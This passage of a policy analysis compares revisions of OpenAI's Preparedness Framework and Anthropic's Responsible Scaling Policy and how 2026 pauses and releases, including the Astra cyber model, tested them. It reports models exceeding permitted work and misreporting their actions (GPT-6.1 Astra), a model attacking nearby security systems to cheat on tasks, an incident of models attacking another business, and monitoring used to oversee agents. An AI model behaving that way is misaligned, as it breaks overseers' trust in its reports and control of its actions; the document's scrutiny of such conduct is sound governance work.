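| Competitors | No clause | OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival lacks similar ones | Yes |
| Emergency drills | At least once a year | No requirement | Yes |
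| Models derived from one below High | No exemption | Usually need no extra safety measures | No |
| Outside checks on test results | Independent audits | Outside testing if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it | No |
| Access for external researchers and governments | OpenAI will "continue to enable" it | No general commitment | No |
| Tests during training | Whenever effective compute more than doubles | No fixed interval | No |
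| Preparedness team | Has a list of duties | Not named | No |

Most of the changes missing from the changelog made OpenAI's work harder to check. The last one also affects the dispute over whether OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team in 2026, because the framework had stopped requiring such a team more than a year earlier.

In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it needed automated tests that could keep up with its more frequent releases of improved models. It also said the quality of safeguards mattered more because its models were getting close to real danger. Both are sensible reasons to revise the framework, and some of the new text is an improvement, including OpenAI's commitment to write a report on the safeguards for each dangerous model and to publish information about them.

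It also lowered one important threshold. Under the 2023 edition, a model was critical in cybersecurity if it could find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects". The new edition requires this only for "many hardened real-world critical systems". In both editions, a model can also reach the top level by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack by itself. Still, OpenAI could more easily have argued under the old wording that Astra fell short.

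The reason for removing the low and medium levels is less convincing. According to the changelog, they "were not operationally involved" in the work, yet medium had been the highest score at which OpenAI could release a model. The new edition requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The old method was to repeat the capability tests on the model with its safeguards on. OpenAI fairly objected that a model that refuses to answer will do badly on such a test even if a determined user could get round the refusals. The new method examines each safeguard separately, which is probably more informative, but it leaves outsiders without a defined level to hold OpenAI to.

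OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework because it didn't fit the new definition of severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI would instead deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, its limits on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) described the change as a move from mandatory testing to voluntary consideration.

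Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agreed that society as a whole has to respond to persuasive AI but thought this didn't excuse OpenAI from testing for it. He pointed to the old critical threshold, a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. Such a model seems capable of causing severe harm. OpenAI could have kept the threshold and concluded that no model was near it.

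A footnote exempts from testing any model that OpenAI makes by distilling, fine-tuning or compressing a model already found to be below High, unless there is reason to believe that the new model is significantly more capable. This makes sense for compression, which rarely makes a model more capable, but less so for fine-tuning, which is further training on selected material. The 2023 edition had warned that fine-tuning might bring out dangerous abilities that ordinary tests miss. If Larkfield fine-tunes a harmless model on virology papers, it may have no reason to suspect a problem until it runs the test that the exemption lets it skip.

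The timing also invites suspicion, because OpenAI loosened several rules shortly before the framework would start to require expensive safeguards. The new edition described OpenAI's models as "on the cusp" of being able to create meaningful risk of severe harm, and two months later the company announced that they were approaching the High threshold for biology. However, honest corrections would tend to come at that time too.

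### The competitor clause

The clause applies if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities and without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements for that kind of risk, on these conditions:

- It has rigorously confirmed that the other developer has done this.
- It judges that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
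- It acknowledges the change publicly.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

Fortune reported criticism of the clause, with a statement from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute. The conditions are stricter than simply letting OpenAI match competitors, and the duty to announce any change would at least alert outsiders. But the standard of comparison is weak. If a rival releases a dangerous model with no safeguards, OpenAI can adopt almost any safeguards it likes, provided it thinks the overall risk won't rise much. That is easier to conclude once the rival's model has created the danger.

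The framework also covers competitors in a second provision, which has fewer conditions. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it takes into account the risk that other companies' models already pose. OpenAI doesn't have to announce when this has affected the result, so the same reasoning could influence an ordinary release decision without any public use of the competitor clause.

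### What each edition required at Critical

The 2023 edition allowed some work to continue on a model that reached critical, or that OpenAI forecast would reach it. The company had to have enough safeguards in place "by the time we reach that risk level" to bring the score down to high. It could continue work that made the model safer, but would "only continue with capabilities-enhancing development if we can reasonably assure ourselves" that it was safe.

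The 2025 edition has a blunter rule, which applies to every category it tracks. OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard, with no exception for safety work.

The word "specified" weakens this considerably. Read literally, it would let Larkfield halt, list safeguards and then resume without having built any of them. Another passage mostly fixes this by requiring safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development as well as after release. But the 2025 edition never defines the Critical standard, and its appendix gives examples of safeguards only for High. OpenAI had put off writing the most demanding part of its rules, saying it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical.

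### Astra, August 2026

The framework had already required some action at the lower threshold. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, and strengthened its safeguards with each later launch.

OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests. It paused all internal work with Astra that did not meet new security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training. It also planned to have government agencies and AI safety organisations test the model. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this may have been the first time a leading developer committed to slowing one of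 its own models over cyber risks.

OpenAI said on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for good results. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, along with many smaller jobs involving Astra. Some Astra training and testing continued because it met the new rules.

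The new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models needed to run. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* described this as "a fifth of the machine", which overstates it, because the percentage applies only to the work OpenAI monitors. That is still a lot of computing power. If the models in a monitored training run need 10,000 chips, OpenAI needs roughly 2,000 more to monitor them.

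The large run restarted on 28 August. Four days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI designated Astra Critical, the first of its models to reach that level. In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into a working attack. In the same post, OpenAI said that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release.

OpenAI supported this with some test results. When testers tried to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. In other tests, the models were given very hard tasks and could cheat by attacking nearby security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this 56% of the time, and Astra never did.

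Those are large improvements, but the post gave no passing score for either test. A model that fails to refuse 8.5% of such requests depends on other protections, such as software that detects and blocks misuse. OpenAI had those protections, and at first it limited Astra's strongest cyber abilities to a small group of testers. It also accepted some inconvenience to customers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

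GPT-6 Astra went on sale later in September. It had taken OpenAI 25 days to get from "cannot rule out" to "sufficient".

### How much of the pause was due to the framework?

OpenAI had another reason to slow down, so the pause alone doesn't show that the framework constrained the company. Its September post described the two-week pause as a response to the Hugging Face incident in July, which did not involve Astra. A company whose models have just attacked another business would probably stop to repair its security whatever its framework contained. In the week of the first Astra announcement, a member of OpenAI's technical staff told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", Axios reported.

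The measures that applied specifically to Astra are better evidence. OpenAI said it monitored all of Astra's tool use because of the 7 August finding, and applied the strictest security rules to Astra because of the possible Critical rating. The framework's written threshold probably settled in advance whether the test results were alarming enough to act on. Without it, staff could have argued about this for weeks. The framework also gave OpenAI a reason to announce the finding, and the announcement made it awkward for the company to carry on as usual.

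The reason for the hold on the largest run is harder to identify. OpenAI linked it to the higher safety and security standards that both the incident and Astra's abilities had made necessary for the training environment.

### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

OpenAI's response supports the case that the framework held. The company acted when it could not rule out a Critical rating, more than three weeks before it confirmed one. It could have kept training while it waited for more tests. It accepted what it called "great cost and delays to frontier research", and none of its three posts on Astra used the competitor clause to justify weaker safeguards.

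OpenAI also slowed down while a major rival did not. Days before the post of 18 August, Anthropic had argued that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. So fear of losing ground did not stop OpenAI from pausing, at least briefly. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign and argued that developers should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards rather than wait for a fixed period.

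A partial pause is also close to what OpenAI had promised in the 2023 framework. That version allowed safety work to continue, and OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work to the more secure systems first. The 2023 text allowed other development if OpenAI could reasonably assure itself that the work was safe, and the company could argue that work meeting the new security rules satisfied that condition.

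But the 2023 edition also required the safeguards to be ready by the time a model reached the top level, and OpenAI did not meet this requirement. Astra already existed when the company discovered how capable it was, and much of the work on it failed the new security rules. In the hypothetical case from 2023, OpenAI had six months' warning and an outside audit before the model reached that level. With Astra, it had a few days of test results, and the model had probably reached the level before they came in.

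The 2025 text called for a halt to development until OpenAI had specified a Critical standard, but some of Astra's development never stopped. OpenAI could point out that the duty applies to a model that has reached Critical, and that Astra had no such rating until 1 September, when the new safeguards were in place. Or it could argue that the security rules of 7 August were the standard, so any work that met them could continue.

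The first answer is correct on a literal reading, but it would make the duty almost meaningless. OpenAI decides when a model has officially reached Critical, so it could always finish the safeguards before declaring the threshold crossed. The second answer is more reasonable, because stopping work in an unsafe environment and continuing it in a safer one serves the purpose of the rule. But it also means that OpenAI wrote the standard during the same weeks it was waiting to meet it, and then judged for itself that it had succeeded.

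None of this shows that the judgement was wrong. OpenAI has published more about Astra's safeguards than the framework required at that stage, and it planned to let outsiders test the model's abilities. But the framework did not require anyone outside the company to agree that the safeguards were sufficient. The 2023 edition would have brought in auditors, but OpenAI removed that requirement before it could apply.

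On balance, OpenAI kept to the purpose of the commitment better than to its wording. The framework changed how the company handled Astra, while the 20% compute promise to the superalignment team seems to have had less effect. But the delay was short, so it is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if meeting the standard took six months. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that the length of such efforts would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify a model's alignment. He also thought that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the pause, so OpenAI may have kept the commitment partly to retain staff.

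### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI did hold back a finished product soon afterwards, cancelling the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra at the end of September. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the company had expected the model to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help. But Jain explained that it had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, as Kanchwala reported in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. One measured whether the model stayed within its permitted work, and the other whether it reported truthfully what it had done.

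Cancelling the release is stronger evidence of restraint than the August pause, which postponed only some of the work behind a release, but it is weaker evidence about the framework. The 2025 edition treats honest, obedient behaviour as one possible part of the case that a dangerous model is safe, but sets no required score for it. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to cancel. Customers don't want a model that exceeds its permissions and then misreports what it did, and the model's predecessor was already on sale.

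Jain gave the public explanation for the cancellation, so her team's tests evidently influenced the decision. But nothing suggests that Altman wanted to go ahead, so the case doesn't show whether she could stop a launch he supported.

In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (2026), Jasper Jackson credited OpenAI for scrapping the model but objected that a private company shouldn't make that decision. The objection applies equally to the release of Astra, because a company with sole authority to cancel a dangerous model can also release one without anyone else's approval.

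OpenAI paused its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October, this time halting both training and evaluation, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The two pauses and the cancellation suggest that OpenAI had become more willing to delay its work, though the delays were still short.

### The revision still to come

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would revise the framework to cover the new safeguards and involve outside organisations in the work. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, the reason was that its models were approaching or reaching thresholds that had once been hypothetical. When OpenAI designated Astra as Critical two weeks later, it still linked to the April 2025 edition. OpenAI had said that it expected, but did not promise, to update the framework before any model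 reached that level. Because it had not done so, it handled its first Critical model without a published Critical standard.

OpenAI does not appear to have published the revised framework by early December 2026, so nobody can yet compare its wording with the old text. OpenAI's other publications suggest its practices have become stricter. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. The 2025 framework concentrates on releases and does not require them for every run.

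On 18 November OpenAI followed this with *Managing frontier AI risk*. 日本時事新聞 reported that a model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before public release. OpenAI trains its most advanced models without a connection to the internet, and it can stop research models within 35 seconds of an order. It also has outsiders test its most capable models before release.

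These measures are more concrete than much of the 2025 framework, and outsiders could in principle check some of them. But OpenAI described them as current practice rather than committing to them, so it can change them without breaking its word. In the September post, OpenAI also called rigorous safety cases an "aspirational north star", which does not commit it to producing them.

No law clearly requires OpenAI to keep these practices in the new text. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which separately covers its duties under the EU's AI Act, describes the Preparedness Framework as the company's own approach, which sometimes exceeds current legal requirements. Where it exceeds them, OpenAI can choose how much to promise.

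The clearest sign of whether the revision is tighter or looser will be its rule on halting development. OpenAI could replace "halt further development" with a list of security controls under which work on a Critical model may continue. That would describe what it did in August fairly accurately, and the controls might be excellent, but it would remove the framework's only call for a complete stop just after that rule first applied to a model. A revision that kept the halt, defined the Critical standard and required an outsider to confirm that a model met it would be tighter than either earlier edition.

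## How did Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy lose its pause commitment?

Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment in February 2026, before it had ever announced that a model required a pause. The commitment had been part of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, since September 2023. Anthropic had revised the policy three times before the withdrawal, and each revision loosened part of it. At the time of the withdrawal, OpenAI still had its rule on halting development when a model reached the top threshold.

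### Version 1.0: the promise

Anthropic was the first developer to publish a safety framework. Its Responsible Scaling Policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and more dangerous models needed higher levels. Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it did not yet know what safeguards such capable models would need.

The pause commitment required Anthropic to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment" of its models if its ability to build them outstripped its ability to follow the safety procedures for their level (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). It covered training as well as release, so it was stronger than Larkfield's virus rule.

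There was one exception for the behaviour of other developers. Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. (They are researchers at GovAI, an organisation that studies how to govern AI.)

### Version 2.0: a longer interval and a wider exception

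In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and admitted four lapses, which Anthropic (2026) still lists in its public log of policy updates:

- It had finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- It had replaced some of the tasks for testing whether models could work on their own, although the policy arguably required it to update the text first.
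- Some tests left out basic techniques for getting a model to show its full ability, such as letting it reason step by step.
- It had not designed the tests in one area to establish the safety margin the policy called for.

Anthropic judged, plausibly, that these lapses posed minimal risk. It also deserves credit for reporting them, since outsiders would probably not have learned that a test finished three days late. But in version 2.0, published the same day, Anthropic relaxed two of the requirements it had missed. It extended the interval between tests from three months to six, and it replaced the fixed safety margin with informal estimates of how capable its models would soon become. A three-day delay doesn't justify adding three months to the interval, but Anthropic also had a better argument, which was that the short interval had made its staff test often instead of testing well.

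It also widened the exception for competitors. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that it would then be adding little to the danger. If it lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate. This was a large change, because a careless rival with a dangerous model is far more likely than the bad actor in the earlier exception, who was on the verge of causing a global catastrophe. Anthropic left the change out of its changelog. OpenAI added its own competitor clause six months later.

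The revision also made useful additions, including a threshold for models that speed up AI research and a requirement to write reports on each model's abilities and safeguards. But by Zhu's count, Anthropic loosened far more of its existing commitments than it strengthened.

### Two changes before ASL-3

Anthropic had committed to defining the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had cited this commitment in reply to a critic who complained that the policy didn't make clear when the company would pause. He wrote that by the time Anthropic reached ASL-3, it would have developed the conditions for pausing after that level.

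Anthropic dropped this commitment in version 2.1, in March 2025. It explained in the changelog that thresholds do not fall into neat levels, and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The explanation is reasonable, but the change allowed Anthropic to reach ASL-3 without having decided what would stop it next. It reached ASL-3 two months later and never clearly defined ASL-4.

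The second change narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which specifies the attackers Anthropic must be able to prevent from stealing a model's weights. At first the standard explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees under the control of a very capable state. On 14 May 2025, in version 2.2, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied ASL-3.

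Anthropic called the revision minor. It argued that the danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen if someone found a way to bypass the safeguards than if someone stole the model. It also said that few employees would be able to steal a model. But a single thief who posted the weights online would also give large numbers of people an unguarded model. The timing is consistent with Anthropic doubting that it could meet the older wording, but also with it examining the standard closely for the first time because it was about to apply it.

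### Where the policy changed what Anthropic did

The work on ASL-3 is the best evidence that the policy was binding in practice. To meet the standard, Anthropic built increasingly accurate classifiers, programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block content that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. In its post announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) said the policy gave it the incentive to build them.

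Anthropic also applied the ASL-3 safeguards without being sure that they were required. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such a trial ends. A developer could have used this uncertainty as an excuse not to add the safeguards.

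Anthropic has an interest in saying that its policy worked, and it might have built the classifiers anyway, since some of its competitors built similar ones. More importantly, Anthropic says it met ASL-3 "at reasonable costs", whereas the pause commitment was meant for cases where the costs of following the policy would be unreasonable.

By early 2026 Anthropic's models were close to another threshold, AI R&D-4, which a model would cross if it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic would then have to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risk from models with goals of their own. On 10 February it announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". It published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's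 work, and two weeks later it replaced the whole policy.

### Version 3.0

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opened with a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 (2026), which took effect on 24 February, omits that language. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it won't promise to follow those recommendations if other developers don't.

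| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | No training or release without adequate safeguards | A promise to delay in two situations that depend on competitors |
| ASL-3 protections | Required | Required |
| Security against theft by states | Required at higher thresholds | Recommended to the industry |
| AI research thresholds | A model that can do an entry-level researcher's job; a model that dramatically speeds up AI progress | A model that could fit two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
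| Written case that the risks from AI research models are acceptable | Required | Recommended to the industry |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Covered | Not covered |
| Reporting | Reports on abilities and safeguards | Risk Reports every three to six months |
| Safety goals | No formal roadmap | Frontier Safety Roadmap, not binding |

Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had but gave up its commitment to stronger ones later. The most concrete of these was protection of a model's weights against theft by state-level attackers, which is Level 4 on a five-level security scale from RAND, an American research organisation. Anthropic defended its decision partly by quoting RAND's judgement that Level 5 is "currently not possible". But the recommendation in version 3.0 of the policy is for Level 4, so the quotation doesn't show that Anthropic was unable to keep that part of its promise.

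Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that reach the new AI research threshold. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until it matches them. Neither promise applies in a close race with at least one careless competitor, which is the situation Anthropic expects. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals didn't match them, but now it starts with weaker safeguards and must strengthen them only if rivals do so first or if it is well ahead.

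The two main additions, the Risk Report and the Roadmap, are about disclosure. In a Risk Report, Anthropic must assess the overall danger from its models, including some it uses only internally, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risk. If that explanation relies heavily on the risk that other companies already create, the board and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it. The Roadmap lists goals such as "moonshot" research on security and central records of all important development work. Anthropic describes these as public goals rather than "hard commitments", but it will grade its own progress on them and try not to lower a goal just because it can't reach it.

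### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Readers found ambiguities in version 3.0 almost at once, and Anthropic revised it four times by July 2026. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it chose. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) states that the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer, even outside the two situations. This wording favors pausing more than version 3.0 did, but outsiders could never show that Anthropic had failed to consider a pause.

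Some changes made the policy stricter. Version 3.2 let the Trust demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and version 3.4 required Anthropic to disclose each redaction. But Anthropic also narrowed the group that must receive a fully unredacted report, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees.

Version 3.3 made one part of the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons harder to meet and another part easier. Under version 3.0, a model crossed the threshold if it could significantly help a team make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. Under version 3.3, the model must be able to replace a world-leading specialist whom the team would otherwise have to recruit, but the weapons only have to be comparable to COVID-19.

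The AI research threshold changed the most. It determines when the two promises to delay apply and when Anthropic must get an outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report. The phrase "two years of progress in one" could mean that AI doubles researchers' productivity or the rate at which AI itself improves. In version 3.1, Anthropic chose the rate of improvement, which is harder to double. In its example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Two normal years in one would then mean a gain of 9 × 9 = 81.

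In version 3.4, Anthropic added a requirement that the overall rate of progress rise. Suppose a chip shortage would have cut the yearly gain from 9 to 3, but AI researchers keep it at 9. They have more than doubled the rate of progress, but this doesn't count because the total is no higher than before. Anthropic reasons that the threshold should detect runaway acceleration, and that progress that is only holding steady may stay steady. It admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

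A model also crosses the threshold if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. In February, the lower of the two old thresholds was the ability to replace one junior researcher.

### Anthropic's case

Anthropic relies mainly on the race argument, and adds that if it fell behind it would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone". Anthropic had hoped that by the time models became this dangerous, governments would be ready to coordinate safeguards that no company could manage alone. It concluded that politics had moved towards competitiveness and growth instead.

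The competitor clause in version 2.0 already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival reached a threshold without equivalent ones, so Anthropic didn't need to delete the pause commitment to avoid falling behind a reckless competitor. Mowshowitz points out that the deletion also lets Anthropic be the first to cross a dangerous threshold without adequate safeguards. The argument that Anthropic must keep up with rivals is weaker in that case, because the leading company sets the pace.

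Williams and Freund reply that if Anthropic had kept the clause and relied on it, it would have had an incentive to argue that its models added little to the danger even when they added a lot. They think it was better to drop the commitment openly than to keep it and use the exception, and that pausing would have left Anthropic behind its rivals.

A related argument is that the threat of a pause gave Anthropic a reason not to declare thresholds crossed, which could mislead the public about the risk. Anthropic's caution over ASL-3 suggests that the company could resist that incentive when the safeguards were practical to implement, but it is little evidence of how the company would behave if declaring a threshold crossed meant halting for a year.

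Anthropic defended the change partly on grounds of honesty. It said it could have kept the appearance of a strict policy by defining ASL-4 so loosely that it was easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's spirit. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 and was not at Anthropic when it made the original commitments, went further in an essay defending the change. In Mowshowitz's summary, Karnofsky thinks developers know too little to choose binding commitments wisely and will regret some of them. Karnofsky also wrote that a world with strong political will to slow AI down might call for a different policy, but that "overreaching" in the present one could have serious downsides.

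Anthropic knew more in 2026 than in 2023, and some of its old rules were poor. Those are reasons to rewrite the thresholds and the lists of safeguards. It is less clear why they are reasons to give up the underlying promise, which was to keep the risk from its models acceptable with whatever safeguards turned out to work.

### The objections

The most damaging complaint is that Anthropic let people believe the promise was firmer than it was. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them "to a mast", like Ulysses. When a critic doubted the pause commitment, Hubinger replied that its conditions were "very clear" and that the critic couldn't have read the policy.

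Anthropic's defenders answer that the policy could always be amended and always had an exception for competitors. Hubinger says he claimed only that the policy drew clear lines, not that the lines would never move. But Anthropic put the promise in the first sentence of its 2025 editions and the exception in a footnote. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports version 3.0, wrote that the early text and many employees' statements had presented a "much more ironclad view" of the commitments, and that this "merits criticism". He also acknowledged that the policy helped recruit people who cared about safety, though he thought other claims by the company had mattered more.

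Thomas recalled that early discussion of something like version 3.0 was widely accessible to staff by January 2025. Anthropic then published two more editions with the "public commitment" language. Outsiders who relied on the promise in 2025 had no way of knowing that it was in question, though Anthropic may not yet have decided to change it.

Critics conclude that nobody should rely on the new promises either. Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic should say it is "intending" rather than "committed" to do things. Thomas replies that Anthropic does what its published policy requires at the time, and that people were wrong to read it as a permanent vow. By that standard, the current text is a good guide to the company's present conduct, but it gives no assurance about the next threshold, since Anthropic can rewrite the text before it gets there. Williams and Freund are more hopeful and think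 the company can rebuild trust by following through. It made a start in April, when it reported that it had achieved two of the Roadmap's goals.

Williams and Freund also worry that other developers will use Anthropic's decision as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without adding anything in return. They hope that rivals will copy the Risk Reports and the Roadmap instead. In April 2026 Meta softened its rule on releasing high-risk models, while Google DeepMind mostly tightened its framework. In August OpenAI paused some of its training. None of this can be confidently traced to Anthropic.

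Finally, Anthropic mostly evaluates itself. It sets the Roadmap's goals, judges whether it has met them, and decides what to redact from its Risk Reports. The yearly outside review checks only whether Anthropic followed its procedures. Anthropic says no established organisations exist to review such reports. Williams and Freund partly accept this, but point out that a promise to hire such reviewers would encourage some to form. In a September essay quoted by Ball (2026) in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Amodei admitted of the company's reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Anthropic has since given outside evaluators, including the testing organisation METR, access to its models similar to that of an employee.

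Chris Painter of METR welcomed the reports but was concerned that, without fixed thresholds, the danger could rise slowly with no single moment that sets off an alarm. Better reporting may not solve that problem. Williams and Freund similarly argue that the world would have noticed if Anthropic had paused, but won't react the same way to a Risk Report in which Anthropic finds the danger unacceptable and then justifies continuing.

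Even so, they became more positive about version 3.0, because they valued the new reports and had never thought Anthropic likely to pause. Their first reaction had been "rather negative", mainly because the pause commitment was gone. Mowshowitz agrees that withdrawing the promise openly was better than quietly breaking it later, but he thinks more was lost, because even a soft commitment had made it harder for Anthropic to go back on its word. Whether the deletion mattered therefore depends largely on whether Anthropic would have kept the promise, which it removed before that could be tested.

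### Version 3.0 under the six tests

Several of the tests for telling a correction from a retreat clearly indicate a retreat. Anthropic may now train a model without the safeguards it thinks the model needs, which the old policy forbade. The Risk Reports and Roadmap goals added to the policy are weaker than the commitment they replaced, because none of them can stop a launch. Nobody outside the company had to agree to the change. The board approved it after consulting the Trust, and Mowshowitz learned that the board had done so only "very recently".

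Anthropic explained its main decision better than Google or OpenAI explained theirs. It announced that it was giving up unilateral commitments and argued for this at length. But it published no redline for version 3.0, though it did for the smaller revisions that followed, and Zhu found that its long account did not identify most of the individual changes. For example, Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy without explanation.

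It is less clear whether the pause commitment had begun to bind. ASL-3 was the part of the policy that had clearly changed Anthropic's decisions, and Anthropic kept it. The pause commitment had not yet stopped anything. Two weeks before the rewrite, the company was finding it difficult to rule out AI R&D-4. Crossing that threshold would probably not have forced a pause by itself, because Anthropic had already written something close to the required case. The next threshold would have required security against state-level attackers, which Anthropic did not expect to achieve alone.

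Version 3.0 corrected some unworkable thresholds but also retreated from the promise behind them. This is re-decoupling if a commitment counts as "about to bind" once a company can see that it will soon be unable to comply. Anthropic said it wanted to restructure the policy "before we reach these higher levels".

### The statement and the pause of November 2026

Nine months after the withdrawal, on 18 November, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Anthropic's shares began trading the next day. The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* that the organisers cited the withdrawal of the pause commitment and accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The signers included many safety researchers and some people who want AI to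 develop faster. The statement shows that the withdrawal did some damage to Anthropic's reputation. The risk of such damage was supposed to keep Anthropic to its promise, but the damage came too late to do so and did not prevent a record share sale.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced that Anthropic was slowing down. News reports ran together three separate measures:

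- Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the classifiers that detect misuse, which it had found were not good enough for more capable models. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes this passage, in which Amodei gave no end date.
- It had delayed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment.
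- It had limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Amodei said no incident had prompted the training delay, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

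These measures count in Anthropic's favour. No rule in its policy clearly required them, and Amodei described six weeks as very substantial in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic never announced a pause under the policy during the 29 months in which it had promised to pause, but it did pause after dropping that promise. In April Mowshowitz had promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused "for an extended period" at real cost, and the company's supporters could reasonably ask whether this qualifies.

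A pause commitment can work without causing a pause, so the comparison with those 29 months is less favourable than it looks. If the commitment makes a company prepare its safeguards in time, as Anthropic says the policy did with ASL-3, the company does not have to pause. In November, by contrast, Anthropic had to hold back models because its classifiers were not ready for them.

The training delay may also be smaller than it sounds. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because Anthropic's research continues during the delay, though he thought this was a slight underestimate. He expected more from another of Amodei's measures, a trial in which Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model to help build the next. He estimated that this would delay the full automation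 of AI research by about two weeks if the company kept to it throughout a period of rapid progress. One reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and was due for a break anyway. Another replied that employees would probably expose a fake pause.

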